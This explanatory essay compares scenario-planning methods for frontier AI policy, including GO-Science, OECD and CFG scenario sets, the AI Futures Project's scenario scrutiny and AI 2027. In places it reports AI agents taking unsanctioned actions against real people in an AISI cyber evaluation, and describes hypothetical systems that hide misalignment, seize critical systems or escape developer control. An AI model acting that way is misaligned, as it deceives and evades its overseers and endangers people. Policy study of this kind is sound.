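# Scenario planning for AI policy under deep uncertainty: expert-built scenarios, model-built scenarios and the use of probabilities

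## Why frontier AI rules are planned with scenarios

Scenario planning means preparing decisions against several described futures instead of a single predicted one. Military staffs, oil companies and water agencies have used it for decades. Governments now apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The UK's Government Office for Science, for example, published a set of AI scenarios in 2023. Governments use scenarios because officials have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen and how much harm they do, as they have for injuries from ladders or lorries, and they may have to write rules anyway.

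Writing a frontier AI rule means deciding at least four things: whom it covers, what it requires, when its duties begin, and what tightens or ends them. All four depend on how AI develops.

A rule can select which developers it covers by how much computing power ("compute") they use to train a model. This works as long as compute tracks capability, but training methods keep getting more efficient. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that at the upper end of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. A threshold that looks sensible today would then miss the models its drafters meant to cover.

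Deciding what to require is no easier. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and doubts that anyone can say what a ban would prohibit until someone defines the term. He calls himself a sceptic of new regulation, but supporters of the ban would need the same definition.

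Start and end dates have been just as unstable. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 (Observer, *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I*, 2026). In the United States, the Department of Commerce suspended access to two new Anthropic models in June 2026 and restored it three weeks later. The department acted under export controls, so it used its own judgement, rather than a condition fixed in advance, to decide when the restriction began and ended.

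### What can be counted and what cannot

In technical usage, risk combines how likely an event is with how severe it would be. A hospital that uses an AI system to transcribe doctors' notes can estimate its risk by checking a thousand transcripts, counting the errors and assessing the harm they cause. Uncertainty means that nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood or the severity. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) gives cyberattacks as an example. Evaluators may know that advanced AI systems can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how much more frequent or damaging attacks will become across an economy.

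Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017), a talk by a researcher at the policy institute RAND, defines the term using only the first two, how the system works and how likely its outcomes are. Two officials who must decide together may each be confident in a probability, but if their probabilities differ and no shared evidence can settle the matter, the decision is still deeply uncertain.

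AI policy is made under deep uncertainty. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that some experts thought severe risks were decades away, while others expected serious dangers to public safety within a few years. More evidence has not resolved this disagreement. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that by the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower improvement of AI models, while President Trump was calling such warnings a hoax.

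A base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened among comparable past cases, would normally settle such a dispute. Motor insurers rely on base rates. A few now exist for frontier AI, mostly for behaviour in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models, disclosed one in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, or about 8%.

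The 8% is an observed frequency, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The evaluation covered seven models. The published counts imply that nine of the ten runs involved one model, which had 43 runs in all, and that the tenth involved another, which had 35. The rate is therefore roughly 21% for the first model, 3% for the second and zero for the other five together, so 8% does not describe any of them. The ten cases were also connected to one another, which makes them weaker evidence than ten independent observations. AISI ran the tests under deliberately permissive conditions and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing, so officials do not have a rate for ordinary commercial use.

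For a catastrophe, or for a runaway acceleration in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, there are no past cases to count. The absence of disasters so far provides very little information about the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 53% every year, four years would still pass without one about one time in twenty, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, the four years since chatbots reached a mass public therefore rule out only annual probabilities above 53%, and no one was proposing a probability that high. Even this calculation assumes that the years are alike, when in fact each year's models can do things that the previous year's could not.

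Severity is somewhat easier to estimate than frequency. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would tell a regulator roughly what a given disaster might cost but not how often it might happen, and a cost–benefit calculation needs both.

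Waiting for data on how often harms occur is also a policy, and possibly a bad one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warned that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but that clear evidence may come only after the chance to use it has passed.

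### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date, a range or a probability. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans rather than to predict. People often confuse the two, partly because both describe the future and partly because a vivid scenario feels like a prediction.

The 2026 safety report contains both a forecast and a scenario on the same subject. The forecast comes from a pilot study, which asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median answer of 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. We will eventually know whether the acceleration happened, and over many such questions a scorer can work out who was better calibrated.

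The scenario "Progress accelerates" describes a 2030 in which AI systems match or surpass humans at cognitive work, pursue broad strategic goals with little supervision and learn new skills while in use. Its route to that point is continued scaling, algorithmic breakthroughs and a growing contribution from AI coding assistants to AI development. The scenario has no probability attached. It can fail by contradicting itself or by making no difference to any decision, but a quite different 2030 would not make it wrong in the way that a forecast can be wrong.

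The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, drew up this scenario together with three others, and Bengio and colleagues adopted all four as plausible:

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI systems can do | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
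| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants that use computers and correct some of their own errors | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month | Computing power on chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people across cognitive work | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The parallels show that technologies have followed each of these paths before, but the OECD picked one case to illustrate each path, so the four cases cannot be used to estimate how common each path is.

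The official range runs from a plateau to rapid acceleration within about four years, and the report finds "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. That does not mean the four paths are equally likely, and the report says developments since January 2025 had largely been consistent with rapid progress. Still, it rules out none of the paths and concludes that contingency planning across several scenarios is "essential". National governments have taken up this range. In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents it to readers in *International AI safety report 2026* (2026).

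### Two families of scenario set

Policy scenarios come in sets, because describing only one future tends to make people expect it. People produce these sets in two quite different ways.

In an expert-built scenario set, people choose and write a small group of futures from evidence and judgement. The practice goes back to the physicist Herman Kahn, who worked in the 1950s at RAND, then a research institute serving the US Air Force. Kahn wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, so that planners would have to reason through the steps. There was no base rate for nuclear war either. Around 1970, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, among them Pierre Wack, turned the technique into a management tool. Their scenarios presented Shell's managers with a sharp rise in the oil price before the shock of 1973. How much this helped the company is harder to establish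 than popular accounts suggest, because the best-known account is Wack's own. The method spread anyway, and *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) examined about 70 scenario studies and found an "intuitive" school that treats the work as an art, built on storylines and group sessions. By then, Shell was using global scenarios for the whole corporation to inform a second set on the strategic questions facing individual operating companies.

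To build scenarios from a model, an analyst runs a computer simulation many times under different assumptions and extracts a small group of futures from the results. Here "model" means the simulation, not a language model. This family also comes from RAND, some forty years later. In a 1993 article, Steven Bankes separated two uses of a simulation. An analyst can put everything known about a system into one model and treat it as a stand-in for the real thing, which makes sense for an aircraft wing. When too much is unknown for that, the analyst can run the model under many combinations of assumptions to see what could happen, without treating any single run as the forecast. Bankes called this exploratory modelling. He and colleagues including Lempert applied it to climate policy in the 1990s and later developed robust decision making, which searches simulated futures for those in which a proposed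 policy fails.

Expert-built and model-built scenarios can both involve computers, but they differ in whether people choose the futures before or after the model runs. Van Notten and colleagues also describe a "formal" school that often relies on simulation, and they point to the emissions scenarios of the UN's climate panel, whose writers drafted storylines first and then used models to put numbers on them. Those scenarios are still expert-built in the sense used here, because people chose the futures before running the model. In a model-built set, people choose the scenarios from the results of the runs. They still decide what goes into the simulation, so a factor that nobody thought to include will be missing from every run, even if there are ten thousand.

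### Assumptions first or decisions first

Either kind of scenario set can enter a decision at two points. Lempert calls the usual order "Agree on Assumptions". The parties first ask what future conditions will be, then which near-term decision is best under those conditions, and then how sensitive that decision is to them. He says this works well when uncertainty is limited. Under deep uncertainty, he argues, analysts understate what they do not know, rival analyses produce gridlock, and a precise-looking picture of the future leaves decision-makers open to surprise.

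The alternative, "Agree on Decisions", reverses the order of the analysis. The parties start from a proposed policy, look for futures in which it would fail, and change the policy to reduce those failures.

A ministry might be considering a rule that requires independent safety tests before release for every model above a compute threshold. Half of its officials expect AI progress to stall and the other half expect it to accelerate. If they must agree on the pace of progress first, they may never get to the rule. They can instead start with the proposed rule and ask what would make it fail. In one possible future, developers need far less compute, so dangerous models fall below the threshold. In another, a lab uses a powerful model internally for months to build its successor before releasing anything. The ministry might then add a capability test to the threshold and extend the testing requirement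 to internal use. Even officials who disagree completely about the odds can accept these amendments if the added burden is small enough.

Defence ministries prepare for contingencies even when their planners disagree about how likely those contingencies are, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction and review. The central dates in AI forecasts have shifted by years in a short time, and the report recommends using these forecasts as raw material for scenarios, not as targets to optimise around.

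The proviso about cost is important, though. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether deliberately slowing frontier AI would do more good than harm. They therefore look for measures that have low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. They find some that would give government better visibility into how far labs have automated their research. They would delay the costly step of steering companies away from the riskiest research until AI systems cross a threshold specified in advance. This approach is sensible, but it works only for measures that have low costs or can wait. When a measure is costly and has to come early, somebody must still judge, whichever question comes first, whether the future it guards against is likely enough to justify the cost.

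## How experts build a set of AI scenarios

### Two uncertainties, four futures

The simplest way to build a scenario set is the two-by-two method. Planners pick two critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the outcome and are hard to predict. They choose two contrasting ways each factor could turn out and write a story about each of the four combinations.

The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes four futures for jobs in 2030. The Forum built them by combining fast or slower AI progress with a prepared or unprepared workforce. In "Supercharged Progress", for example, AI advances exponentially, most workers are ready for it, and businesses reorganise themselves around AI.

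A group can draw up such a grid in an afternoon, and it is easy to remember, but it covers only two uncertainties. An official who writes safety rules would also want to know whether the powerful systems in Supercharged Progress stay under their operators' control, and whether anyone can download and modify them. The grid has no axis for either question, so whoever writes the story has to pick an answer, and readers may never notice that a different answer would have fitted the grid just as well.

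Planners can add more uncertainties, but each new one with two outcomes doubles the number of scenarios, so three uncertainties give eight scenarios and five give 32. No ministry will test a policy against 32 scenarios, so planners need a defensible way to discard most of them.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built the set of scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed through workshops and reviews, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh.

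The team first listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Grouping makes the task manageable, but it combines uncertainties that can vary independently. The safety group, for instance, included both whether developers understand how their models work and whether societies have put AI in charge of critical systems. A future in which developers understand their models poorly but societies keep AI out of critical systems fits neither end of the safety axis.

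Next, the team gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030. For example, capability could improve gradually, with systems that respond to requests under human oversight, or it could reach an early form of artificial general intelligence, which sets its own goals and improves itself. GO-Science calls this "an unrealistically binary simplification", but needed it to keep the list of combinations short enough to work through. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each gave the 32 combinations.

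To shorten the list, GO-Science used morphological analysis, in which planners list every combination of the uncertainties' possible outcomes and remove the inconsistent ones. They compare outcomes two at a time and, when two contradict each other, discard every combination that contains both, so they don't have to judge each complete future.

One such check asks whether open access is compatible with high safety. Open access means that many small developers compete and anyone can run their models, while high safety means that safety measures are reliable and keep up with the technology. GO-Science's experts saw a tension between the two, because authorities find it harder to regulate dispersed developers. But outsiders can inspect open models and find their faults. If a planner decides that the difficulty of regulation matters more and rejects the pairing, 8 of the 32 futures are eliminated,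 because the pairing fixes two of the five axes and leaves two options on each of the other three (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

The planner might then reject futures that combine open access with high global cooperation, since the experts thought cooperation difficult when nobody controls access. This pairing also appears in eight futures, but the planner has already rejected four of them, so 20 remain. If the planner also thinks that very capable AI would set off an arms race, rejecting high capability with high cooperation removes another four. These three judgements halve the list to 16, while GO-Science's own checks left 13.

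My planner is hypothetical, and the method chapter does not list the pairings that GO-Science rejected. But the team did not reject every pairing its experts found less natural. The experts thought high capability went best with controlled access, because the most capable models would need computing power that only large companies could afford. Yet one of the final scenarios has the maximum score for both capability and open access. A stricter team would have rejected that pairing and left out the scenario in which anyone can download an extremely capable model. The final set of scenarios therefore depends heavily on how implausible a pairing has to be before the team rejects it.

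Experts then voted on the 13 survivors to help GO-Science find five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Finally, the team replaced the crude extremes with scores from 1 to 5 and wrote a full narrative for each scenario:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** developers release highly capable but unreliable open-source models, and misuse and accidents follow.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** technology firms deploy capable but specialised systems, and automation provokes a public backlash.
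- **AI "Wild West":** many different actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and malicious use grows.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** very general systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully.
- **AI Disappoints:** progress is slower than many expected, and investors look elsewhere.

### The 2026 update

GO-Science replaced this set in June 2026, working with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has six uncertainties instead of five. Peer reviewers had commented on the earlier set, and in response the team separated job losses from adoption, so that a scenario could show people using AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It also scored the new scenarios from 1 to 5:

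| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be good or bad. A 5 for security means that AI systems behave as intended and misuse is limited, but a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The scale spans the range that GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability describes systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

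In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, organisations give AI systems little autonomy, and the economic gains are small. Open Frontier has the same capability score, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best proprietary ones. Businesses, criminals and hostile states all benefit from cheap AI.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score. In both, AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could do. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles, only half of the displaced workers find new work, and much of the profit leaves the UK. Comparing the two is useful for a labour ministry because workers fare very differently even though AI's abilities are the same.

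Take-Off is the most extreme of the five scenarios. AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, partly because AI has automated AI research. The leading system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it hides this while gaining control over critical systems. The United States and China are in an arms race, so nobody wants to slow down to check the system.

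Annex C compares these scenarios with the earlier ones. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn, and its adoption score fell from 2 to 1 because GO-Science now considers 1 the lowest plausible level by 2030. The annex lists Slow Burn's access score as rising from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself lists it as 3, so one of these must be an error. The "Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 to make it a story about slowing progress. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because job losses on that scale would require a great many firms to adopt AI.

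The largest change was to the two scenarios that had a capability score of 5. GO-Science judged that they overlapped and merged them into Take-Off. This made room for an entirely new scenario, Augmented Growth, which the team added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

GO-Science says it used the same methodology as in 2023, but the steps it describes for the update are those of a revision. The team reviewed the uncertainties, rewrote the evidence and the narratives, and tested them in workshops and peer review. GO-Science mentions no new shortlist or second vote. Four of the five scenarios therefore come from choices that experts made in 2023, and the fifth was not selected in that year's vote.

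### How much of the future five scenarios cover

Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. GO-Science describes five of them, or about 0.03%.

That percentage overstates the problem. For most policies it hardly matters whether adoption scores 3 or 4, and many of the 15,625 combinations would make no sense as stories. If each uncertainty could only be high or low, there would be 64 combinations, and five scenarios would cover about 8% of them.

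Pairings are a better measure of how widely the scenarios are spread, because policies often fail when two conditions coincide. A rule that relies on developers to monitor their users might work for very capable models and for freely downloadable ones, but not for models that are both. Six uncertainties form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 possible combinations of scores, so there are 375 pairings in all. Each scenario contains 15 of them. GO-Science's five scenarios never repeat a pairing, so together they contain 75, or 20% of the total, which is the most that any five scenarios could contain. Covering all 375 would take at least 25 scenarios, far more than most officials would read.

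The 2026 set lacks some important combinations. Take-Off is its only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest possible security score. If a policy fails in Take-Off, an official cannot easily tell whether the cause was AI's high capability or its misalignment. The 2023 set had two scenarios with maximum capability, with safety scores of 1 and 4, and one of them also had maximum open access. No scenario in the 2026 set combines very high capability with open access, although that combination is the most important one for testing a law on open-weight models.

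Departments can narrow the coverage further. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question for health and care was how the UK would deploy advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. That may be right, but the department dropped both scenarios in which progress slows, so planners using the remaining three would never test a staffing plan that depends on highly capable AI against a future in which the AI falls short.

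### Varying only capability

Planners can avoid having too many combinations by varying only one factor. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) varied the pace of AI progress, using the OECD's four trajectories in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the research, interviewed experts and used past trends to make each trajectory more concrete. They then scored what AI could do in each one on nine indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, again from 1 to 5. Each trajectory also has two variants with different scores. For example, "Forgetful AI" is a variant of continued progress.

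Their criterion was whether the evidence was strong enough to discount a trajectory. For these four it was not, and the experts they consulted agreed. This test is less subjective than asking which futures are interesting, but a great many futures would pass it, so the authors still had to decide that four trajectories and eight variants were enough. They also left out who controls the AI, how many people use it and whether countries cooperate, so a ministry would have to add all of that before it could test most policies.

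The two sets also differ in their worst case for AI progress. The OECD used evidence up to October 2025, and in its lowest trajectory AI in 2030 is still at roughly the level of that time. GO-Science has no equivalent. Its three rates of progress correspond to the OECD's upper three, and even in Slow Burn and Open Frontier progress slows only after 2028. GO-Science considers AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", because developers could find new uses for existing systems even without radical improvements.

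This is a good reason to expect AI to remain useful, but a weaker reason to leave out a plateau scenario. AI systems had improved by June 2026, so a plateau at the October 2025 level was out of date, but progress could still have stopped at the newer level. If a law imposed strict duties only once models reached some higher capability, and progress stopped before then, the duties would never take effect and the harms from existing models would continue. None of GO-Science's five scenarios would reveal that flaw.

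### Nine yes-or-no conditions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used more uncertainties than GO-Science. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, CFG began with 25 factors that could change major policy, investment or research decisions, and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. It also dropped public backlash, because backlash mostly acts through other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement.

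Each remaining factor became a condition that either holds or does not, and many of these conditions have numerical thresholds. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole research and development process at least threefold. Two readers are more likely to agree on whether such a condition holds than on where a scenario falls along an axis with broad descriptions at each end.

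Nine yes-or-no conditions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of conditions that should not occur together, and some of its reasons for excluding them were much stronger than others.

One triplet, which combines a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement, is close to a logical contradiction. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of every competitor and a narrow American lead is less than a year, so the front-runner cannot be an American company. It could be an international consortium, but that would require an agreement. A Chinese front-runner would also avoid the contradiction, so to reject the triplet the team had to assume that American companies would stay in the lead. Rejecting it removes 64 combinations.

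Another rejection depends much more on judgement. CFG considered it unrealistic for the United States and China to enter an escalating AI race before AI research is automated, because AI would not become enough of a national security priority. I find this less convincing, because governments raced to build nuclear weapons and to reach the Moon, and neither technology could improve itself. This judgement removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

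CFG also left out some futures that it considered plausible. It included powerful open-weight models only in scenarios where people misuse them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. As a result, an official who wants to restrict open-weight models can see what the restriction might prevent, but has no scenario in which the models do little harm and the restriction mainly holds back useful work.

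The team grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. It excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the work independent of commercial interests, whereas GO-Science had consulted staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both choices are defensible, because company researchers may know more about upcoming AI developments but also have an interest in how governments respond.

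The published set has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In Big AI, a few large companies lead steady progress. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident slows development, and in Take-off, AI research becomes fully autonomous. In Arms Race, governments back the competition. In CFG's first draft, Arms Race ended in acute conflict, but some experts thought the rivals might compete for years without fighting. The team kept both as separate endings, "Hot War" and "Multipolar World".

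CFG then placed the finished scenarios on a chart by speed of progress and concentration of development to help readers navigate the set, and warned that the positions are approximate. A two-by-two grid is less limiting at this stage than at the start because the scenarios already include the other uncertainties.

| Set | Who chose the scenarios | Main criterion | What varies | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
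| GO-Science | The team, with an expert vote in 2023 and its own revision in 2026 | Diverse and informative | Six uncertainties | None |
| Hobbs and colleagues | OECD staff, after expert interviews and review | The evidence cannot rule them out | AI capability | None |
| CFG | The team, revised after expert feedback | Consistent, plausible and relevant to policy | Nine yes-or-no conditions | Considered, then rejected |

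The three sets of scenarios share contributors, so they are not independent evidence about the future. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's scenarios and either advised on or reviewed GO-Science's update. Dexter Docherty worked on the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's scenarios and advised GO-Science in 2023. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but when all three sets include a rapid acceleration, that agreement comes partly from the same people working on them.

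### What a vote can miss

GO-Science held a vote because thirteen scenarios were too many and because it wanted to draw on the insights of a large group. Voting also makes it harder for a small team to choose only the futures it already has in mind.

People usually vote for scenarios one at a time, but diversity is a property of the whole set. Suppose ten experts each choose two futures from a list of four. Six worry most about war and vote for two versions of an arms race. The other four vote for a future with mass unemployment and one with widespread fraud. Both arms races win by six votes to four, so the set contains only arms races, even though every expert voted sensibly.

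Something like this may have happened in 2023. Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge were both selected, and GO-Science later merged them because they overlapped. Yet by total difference in scores across the five axes, they were the second most different of the ten pairs. They shared the theme of misaligned AI, which the scores did not capture well. A set of scenarios can therefore have widely varying scores and still include two that are much alike.

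Experts could instead vote on complete sets of scenarios. But there are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, so somebody would first have to pick a few sets for them to compare. The vote would still tend to favour futures that most experts already take seriously. Planners who want to be surprised might reserve one place for a future that only a few experts chose, if those experts could defend it well.

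### Axes that move together

GO-Science says in its glossary that axes should be independent, but in Annex B it lists how its own axes affect one another. Some connection is unavoidable, because a scenario in which nothing influences anything else would not be believable. But if two axes always move together, the second adds little, and the scenarios never show what would happen if the two moved separately.

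GO-Science generally assumes that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score above 1 has an adoption score of at least 4. The team acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist, and that this combination could also mean fewer job losses.

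GO-Science cites evidence that AI adoption by UK businesses more than doubled after late 2023, as models improved, but that only about one in four firms used AI in 2026. In those firms, fewer than a third of employees used it. Capability can clearly stay well ahead of use for a few years, so the gap could last until 2030.

The 2023 set did include such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the merger removed that combination. I think this is the most serious gap in the update. A finance ministry that expects AI to make public services cheaper should test its budget against a world in which the technology works but the savings don't follow, and with the current set it would have to write that scenario itself.

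CFG tried to prevent the problem by selecting causally independent factors at the start. This helped, but some factors were still linked. For example, the team ruled out a US–China race without automated research, which made one of its nine conditions depend on another.

### Leaving out UK policy

Both GO-Science sets sensibly exclude new interventions by the UK government. If a scenario already included a licensing system for frontier AI, officials could not use that scenario to find out what licensing would change.

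As a result, the futures tend to be bleak. In 2023, GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign scenarios because it wanted to put policies under strain, and because most of the experts it spoke to thought good outcomes would require government action. Augmented Growth has since made the set less one-sided, but it also shows how hard it is to keep policy out of a scenario. In it, the EU and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, have agreed on shared safety standards, so the UK government has presumably already acted. An official who tested a proposal for international standards against this scenario would find much of the proposal already in place.

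The exclusion can also make a policy look better than it is. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and the government introduces nothing new in response, so almost any help for displaced workers would be an improvement. But GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Officials therefore need to add what ministers would otherwise have done to the scenario, and compare the new policy with that.

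CFG instead made government action part of the scenarios. One of its nine conditions is a binding agreement between parties including the United States, the EU and China to restrict the development of the most powerful models. No single government can bring this about, so each has reason to prepare for futures with and without an agreement. GO-Science's approach works better for a rule that a government could adopt on its own, provided that someone writes down what the government would do without the rule.

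## Testing a policy in one detailed story or a game

Experts can test a policy by working through a single future step by step, either by writing a story with dated events or by having people play it out as a game. A set of scenarios can show an official that a policy might fail if AI progress speeds up, but it rarely follows any one future closely enough to show how. With a single story or game, experts cover fewer futures but learn more about the order of events, including who acts first, what they know at the time and how everyone else responds.

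### Writing the policy into the story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies this idea to individual proposals. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. The writer puts the policy into the story on a realistic date and keeps asking what happens next. At each step, the writer asks whether any company or government could do better for itself by acting differently. If so, the writer needs to explain why it doesn't.

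A policy can fail this test because it comes too late. While drafting its own story, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. But a robust agreement requires technology to check that neither side is cheating, and much of it did not exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop this technology, and changed its real policy priorities as a result.

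A policy can also leave everyone's incentives unchanged. Countries that sign an AI safety agreement may still want to race, so a believable story has to include their attempts to get out of it. Some proposals also lack a next step. The group quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what a country that beat China to human-level AI would do with its one-year lead. It could sabotage China's AI programmes, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, and "win the race" doesn't specify which an official should choose.

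Liability is the group's example of a policy that misses the main problem. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes frontier AI developers strictly liable, meaning they must pay for harm their systems cause even if they were not careless. By 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using its Agent-4 system internally to speed up its AI research fiftyfold. OpenBrain does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but DeepCent takes the lead if OpenBrain shuts the system down. The group grants that the law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but sees no role for it at this point.

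Liability would not change OpenBrain's decision in this example because it makes a company pay only after the harm has occurred. A court can take no more than the company owns, and OpenBrain may expect to be worth very little if DeepCent overtakes it. In the worst case, no court survives to award damages. To change that decision, a law would have to apply while Agent-4 is still in internal use, perhaps by requiring an outside test before Agent-4 can do research. But an American law would slow only the American side, so OpenBrain would still worry about DeepCent.

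Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which the courts still function and liability might work well. The group accepts this, and also that a modest policy need not save the world on its own. It suggests finding a story in which such a policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to distort the original to produce it.

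Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The group compares the story to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client should ask for a blueprint, but shouldn't award the contract just because the builder has one. One reader objected that political leaders often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be less realistic than it looks. The group allows for irrational actors but wants the writer to state the reason for their behaviour, which is fair but hard to do when a leader acts on a whim.

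### AI 2027 and its grades

OpenBrain and DeepCent come from AI 2027, a story that the group published in April 2025. In it, coding agents improve through 2025, and OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. AI automates much of the company's coding in early 2026, and China's government combines the country's AI projects later that year. In 2027, AI advances from fully automating coding to becoming superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the outcome as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It also reports that millions of people read the story, including US Vice President JD Vance.

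AI 2027 is an unusual kind of prediction. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but less useful for thinking things through. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the story, so he thought the story was more likely than not to be early.

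The team has since checked the story against events. For AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), it estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the story, so that 100% would mean exactly on schedule. Its overall answer was about 65%, although the individual results varied a lot:

| Prediction for 2025 | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
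| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenBrain's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between the top US companies |

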